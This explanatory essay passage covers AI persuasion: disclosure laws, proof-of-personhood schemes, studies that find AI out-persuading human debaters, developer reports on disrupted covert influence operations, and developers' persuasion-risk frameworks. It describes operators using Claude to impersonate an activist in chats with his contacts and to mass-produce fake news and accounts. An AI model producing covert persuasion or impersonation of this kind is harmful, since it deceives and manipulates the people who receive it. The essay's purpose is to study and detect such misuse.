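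### What the law asks senders to disclose

Disclosure rules are meant to make detection unnecessary. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Amendments in 2026 gave companies with generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start doing this. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

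A voluntary EU code of practice explains how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. Its first draft, from December 2025, recommended combining several methods, including signed information attached to a file and an invisible watermark in the content, because no single method is reliable enough. Copying text from a chat window into an email usually removes the attached information, so only a watermark in the words could survive.

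The Act exempts much of the AI-written text people receive. Its duties for users of AI don't apply to personal, non-professional activity, so a friend who has a chatbot write a thank-you note doesn't have to say so. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing.

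California's 2018 bot-disclosure law is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Clearly stating that the account is a bot is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is almost entirely automated, so it doesn't obviously cover someone who pastes a chatbot's arguments into their own posts. It also doesn't cover a bot that argues about religion or policing without trying to sell something or influence a vote.

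Both laws work best on companies that regulators can reach and that have a reputation to protect. Fraudsters are already breaking the law, so they have no reason to obey another rule. If most honest senders label their AI messages, readers may also start to assume that unlabelled messages come from people, which would help senders who hide their AI use. Experiments also suggest that labels do little to reduce persuasion, even when readers believe them.

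### Proving that a person is there

Proof-of-personhood schemes let people show that they are human, rather than trying to detect AI. An organisation checks each person once and issues a digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name. The website can limit each holder to one account, which would make it much harder for one operator to run thousands of fake accounts.

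Making sure that nobody enrols twice is difficult. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, uses a device that scans a person's irises and turns the image into a code, which the system compares with the codes of people who have already enrolled. This requires keeping some information derived from everyone's eyes, and people can't change their irises after a leak as they would a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data there, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans.

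Using government identity documents avoids the iris scan but excludes people who don't have them. A badly designed system could also let the issuer trace which websites someone visits, which would be dangerous for a dissident or someone seeking help with abuse.

A credential shows only that a person enrolled, and that person may have sold it or let a chatbot write every message. The Zurich researchers were real people, so each could have obtained a credential.

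### Claims still need checking

Detectors, watermarks, labels and credentials can identify a source, but they don't show whether an argument is sound. For example, a clearly labelled chatbot can post the correct figure for hospital waiting times while a person with a valid credential posts a false one.

Software that looks for persuasion doesn't settle the matter either, because an accurate warning to leave before a flood is also meant to persuade.

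## How a society would notice that a threshold had been passed

A society needs experiments with many participants to judge whether AI systems in general have become as persuasive as people. A bank can catch a chatbot posing as a customer, and a reader can catch a false claim, without learning this. Somebody has to run the experiments, publish them and draw attention to them. The experiments also need a precise question, because "as persuasive as people" can mean many things.

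### Why there is no single crossing

In a May 2025 issue of the newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed persuasion beyond human ability among the worries that had moved from theory into real products. In June 2026, he wrote in *Import AI 462* that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans".

Both announcements can be right, because they rest on different comparisons. The first was about an experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered quiz takers towards particular answers more often than people with a financial incentive did. The second was about elite debaters and professional canvassers, who are much harder to beat.

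Whether a threshold appears to have been passed also depends on the judges and the medium. In the five-minute Turing tests, online participants judged LLaMa with a persona to be the human more often than chance, but students did not. In 2025, listeners could still recognise most systems as AI in spoken conversation.

AI's lead also varies with the topic and the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one UK policy issue to 9.6 on another. The lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position they heard. Of these people, 48% supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

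The original title of that preprint claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. The new title usefully corrects this by adding the medium. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Their persuaders were all strangers to their listeners, so the experiment can't show whether AI is more persuasive than someone's doctor or oldest friend. When they measured opinions again months later, AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

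### Dating a crossing

A test shows whether a machine passes on the day of the test. If one model fails in January and a newer one passes in December, AI crossed the threshold sometime in between, and nobody can say when without testing the models released during the year.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on an autonomous debating system that could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Their own experiments, in which AI beat elite debaters, began in October 2025. AI therefore overtook debaters sometime in those four years or so, though this estimate is loose because competitive speeches and private text chats are different contests.

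The start of such an interval is also less certain than the end, because a model that is able to pass may still fail if its instructions are poor. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona prompt and 73% with one. If Jones and Bergen had tested it only without the persona prompt, they would have recorded a failure.

Researchers could estimate more precisely when a threshold was passed by giving old models the same test as new ones. One of the AI persuaders in the 2026 comparison was a version of ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, so some of the ability may have existed well before anyone measured it. But companies retire their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and outsiders can no longer test them after that.

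### From parity to a lead

Early reviews of the research found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined the results of 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants in total. AI communicators matched human ones overall but were less effective at changing what people intended to do. The review covered virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. It appeared online in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, so it must mostly have concerned older kinds of software than today's LLMs.

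*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies that compared an LLM directly with people and reported enough data. Together they had 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. On average, LLMs were more persuasive than people by 0.02 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.05 less persuasive to 0.09 more persuasive. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the average lead is about half a point.

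However, the individual results varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of zero therefore seems to come partly from clear wins and clear losses cancelling out, and not only from ties.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out what made the difference. When they considered the model, the subject and the format together, LLMs did about half a standard deviation better, relative to people, in conversations than in single messages. That would fit the 2026 results, which came from conversations. But they estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and their analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4 with the other factors held constant, which is hard to believe. When they looked at format alone, the advantage of conversation was about a tenth as large and could have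 been due to chance.

A review of this kind is also out of date by the time it is published. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025 and published in December. Five of their 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time the review appeared, the experiments in which AI beat debaters were already under way.

Averaging results across studies adds to the delay. Suppose seven equally large studies test successively better models, and the AI's lead over people is −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. The average is zero, so a review would report parity, even though the AI drew level in the fourth study and the latest model is 6 points ahead. The most recent comparisons are therefore a better guide to current systems than the average, which describes a typical past system.

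| Source | Evidence | AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wang | Published August 2023 | People, in 121 experiments | About equal |
| Hölbling and colleagues | Studies found by May 2025 | People, in seven studies | Equal on average, with wide variation |
| Liu and colleagues | First posted May 2025 | People with a financial incentive | AI ahead |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | October 2025 to May 2026 | Debaters, canvassers and laypeople | AI ahead of every group |

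The trend in the table does not measure progress exactly, because the later studies also used different tasks and longer conversations. If Hackenburg and colleagues had limited every AI to human speed and message length, they would have reported a tie with the coached debaters, and the published results might still suggest that AI is only as persuasive as people.

### Fourteen months to publication

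Jones and Bergen posted their results on GPT-4.5 in March 2025, and the journal article appeared in May 2026. In those fourteen months, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. GPT-4.5 was no longer available by the time the article appeared, so anyone who waited for peer review before accepting that a machine had passed would have learned of it only after the model was withdrawn.

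But waiting had advantages. The journal article added fifteen-minute games, which partly answered the objection that the original games were too short. The preprint on expert persuaders also changed. In June, Clark told his readers that AI had raised 10.8 pence more for charity from each £1 bonus than the canvassers had. The revised version puts the difference at 14.7 pence and adds a September follow-up, which found that most of AI's effect on opinions had faded.

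Hackenburg and colleagues have released the data outsiders need to reproduce their results, but only 24 example transcripts of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work, does not allow them to share the rest, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model.

### From the laboratory to daily life

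People who accept the laboratory results can still disagree about how much those results matter. Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than what a persuader has to do first, which is get someone's attention, and that shifting a view the person may have held for years is harder still. He doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim.

The strongest results came from unusual conditions. Participants in the expert comparison were paid and chatted for a median of 14 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear how far people will choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its effect on each of them.

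Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 2% of them stay for a long chat with its AI, and the chat changes the vote of one participant in 20. The campaign gains 1,000 votes. With a model twice as persuasive, it would gain 2,000. If the campaign kept the old model but got 10% of voters to chat, it would gain 5,000.

Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. Any campaign would want that advantage, but it would not transform an election on its own.

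Chatbots already have people's attention, so nobody has to lure them into a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they cite research in which such conversations shifted political views. A popular assistant that slightly favored one political side could reach far more people than a campaign's text messages. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each conversation would only replace an effect that had faded.

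A campaign that moved a thousand votes in a million would shift the vote by 0.1 percentage points. That can decide a close election, but it would be almost impossible to see. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly a million respondents.

Competition between parties could hide larger effects. If one party's chatbot wins over 20,000 voters and its rival's wins over 19,000, the first party gains only 1,000 votes on balance, although chatbots changed how 39,000 people voted. The lack of a visible swing is therefore fairly good evidence that no side has gained a large advantage from AI, but AI could still have influenced many people.

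Experiments during real elections come closer to daily life. Simon describes one in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. But these people had also agreed to take part, so the experiment doesn't show how many voters would start such a conversation themselves.

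### What investigators have found

Developers can sometimes see a covert campaign while its operators are still preparing it, because the operators type their plans into a chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The company stopped them between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic used the Breakout Scale to rate how far each one spread. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table shows six of the nine.

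| Operation | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | One |
| Influence for hire, run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Live chats with the activist's contacts | Two |
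| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts, also carried by local news outlets | Four |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. The operations with the widest reach used state media, which already had listeners. This supports Simon's argument about attention, since the French agency could produce thousands of articles in about 20 languages and still not find readers.

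OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the same pattern. A supposed research institute claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote it on social media. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the social media posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

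These cases are not a fair sample of covert campaigns. A developer can find only operators who use its own model, and it will more easily find those who are careless or prolific. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer would not appear in either company's records. Anthropic also stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their small reach.

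Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly see what happens once an operation goes live, and that it then relies on other companies' data and public sources. It nevertheless concludes that the Kenyan posts did not influence any real people. Likes and replies can't establish that, because most people who read a post neither like it nor reply to it.

The Iranian case shows another weakness of measuring spread. Operators whom Anthropic linked to an exiled opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because it used several platforms and distributed its material through the group's media outlets and supporting accounts. That rating doesn't measure how strongly a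 message affects each recipient. A message from a trusted acquaintance may be much more persuasive than one from a stranger, and the operators were also compiling psychological profiles of people in Iran. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone changed their mind.

### Telling absence from concealment

Investigators would find few cases of covert AI influence if it were rare, but also if it were common and well hidden. The Zurich researchers posted on Reddit for months, and the forum's moderators learned of it only because the researchers told them. That one proven case of concealment doesn't show how many others there are.

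Researchers can estimate how common AI-made text is by checking a random sample of posts, rather than relying on which accounts people report. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), Sun and colleagues ran a detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it labelled AI-made rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on the essay site Medium and from 2.1% to 39.0% on the question site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit.

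A detector's errors distort such counts, but researchers can correct for them. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F as before, and s for the share of posts that the detector labels AI-made:

true share = (s − F) / (H − F)

The posts flagged in January 2022 predate ChatGPT, so probably almost all of them were false alarms, and their share gives a rough value for F. If the detector catches 90% of AI-made posts, the true share in October 2024 was about 40% on Medium and 1.3% on Reddit.

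These figures are two years old. Hackenburg and colleagues say AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. But most AI-written posts are not part of a covert campaign. Many come from people who wanted help with their English or a quicker way to advertise a business. The counts therefore show how much opportunity there is for hidden influence, but not how much of it is happening.

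Investigators could compare lists to estimate how many campaigns they have missed. Suppose AI developers find 30 campaigns in a year, social media platforms find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The developers caught 12 of the platforms' 40, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 100, and 42 of those appear on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both mostly find the clumsy campaigns, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

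A platform could also test its detection by having an outside team run harmless AI accounts, with users' general consent, and counting how many its staff find. If the staff found 10 of 50, the campaigns they had already exposed would probably be a small part of the total.

Both methods count campaigns, but neither shows whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Measuring that requires control over who receives the messages. A party that openly uses a chatbot could contact a random selection of voters, then survey everyone, including those who never replied to the chatbot. A platform could hide suspected posts from a random half of its users and compare the two halves later.

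If AI has little influence in daily life, such tests should find few hidden accounts and no difference between the groups. If it has a lot of influence that people don't notice, the audits should find unreported accounts, and the voters who received the messages should differ from those who didn't. Until somebody runs tests like these on a large scale, the failure to see mass influence is only weak evidence about small effects. It is stronger evidence against very large ones, which would be hard to miss in ordinary polls unless they cancelled out.

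### What developers watch for

Developers could be the first to notice that a threshold had been passed, since they can test a model before releasing it. OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it graded models from low to critical on persuasion and other dangers, and it was not supposed to release a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. It rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion.

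In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that the framework tracks. It said it would instead deal with the risk through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't measure either. But misuse investigations start from suspicious accounts, so they would not reveal that an ordinary model, used as intended, had become more persuasive than people.

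Besides the Russian campaign, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably of Chinese origin, that covertly campaigned against building data centres in the United States.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out which model abilities would require extra precautions. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale.

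Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on severe harm, is much higher than the persuasion threshold. A model could beat every debater at discussing UK policy and still fall short of it, because the debates caused no severe harm. If Google DeepMind reports that a model has not reached its threshold, that does not show that the model is less persuasive than people.

The clearest evidence that AI models outperformed experts came from a government institute and several universities, which tested models already on sale. The public therefore learned of this after the models had been in use for some time.

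### How confident people are in their own detection

Many people already doubt that they can recognise AI-generated content. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults, conducted in June 2025 and published that September, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text. But 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could.

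This doubt is well founded for text, where most people do little better than guessing. But Pew asked about pictures, videos and text together, and some of these may be easier to detect than others. The survey also asked people how confident they were without testing their skill. The less confident half may be no worse at detection than the rest, since confidence predicted accuracy poorly in most of the experiments.

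Someone can also tell a pollster that she can't recognise AI and then read her next email without wondering who wrote it. In the experiments with Alex's emails, people who heard nothing about authorship assumed a human had written them, even if they often used AI themselves. A general belief about AI seems to have little effect on readers unless something reminds them of it as they read.

The survey also doesn't show what people believe about persuasion. A person may accept that a chatbot's prose could fool her and still be sure it couldn't change her politics. To find out whether the public has noticed the persuasion threshold, pollsters would need to ask people whether AI can change minds better than a skilled human can, and whether it could change their own. The two answers might differ a good deal, because people have long tended to believe that advertising and propaganda affect others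 more than themselves.
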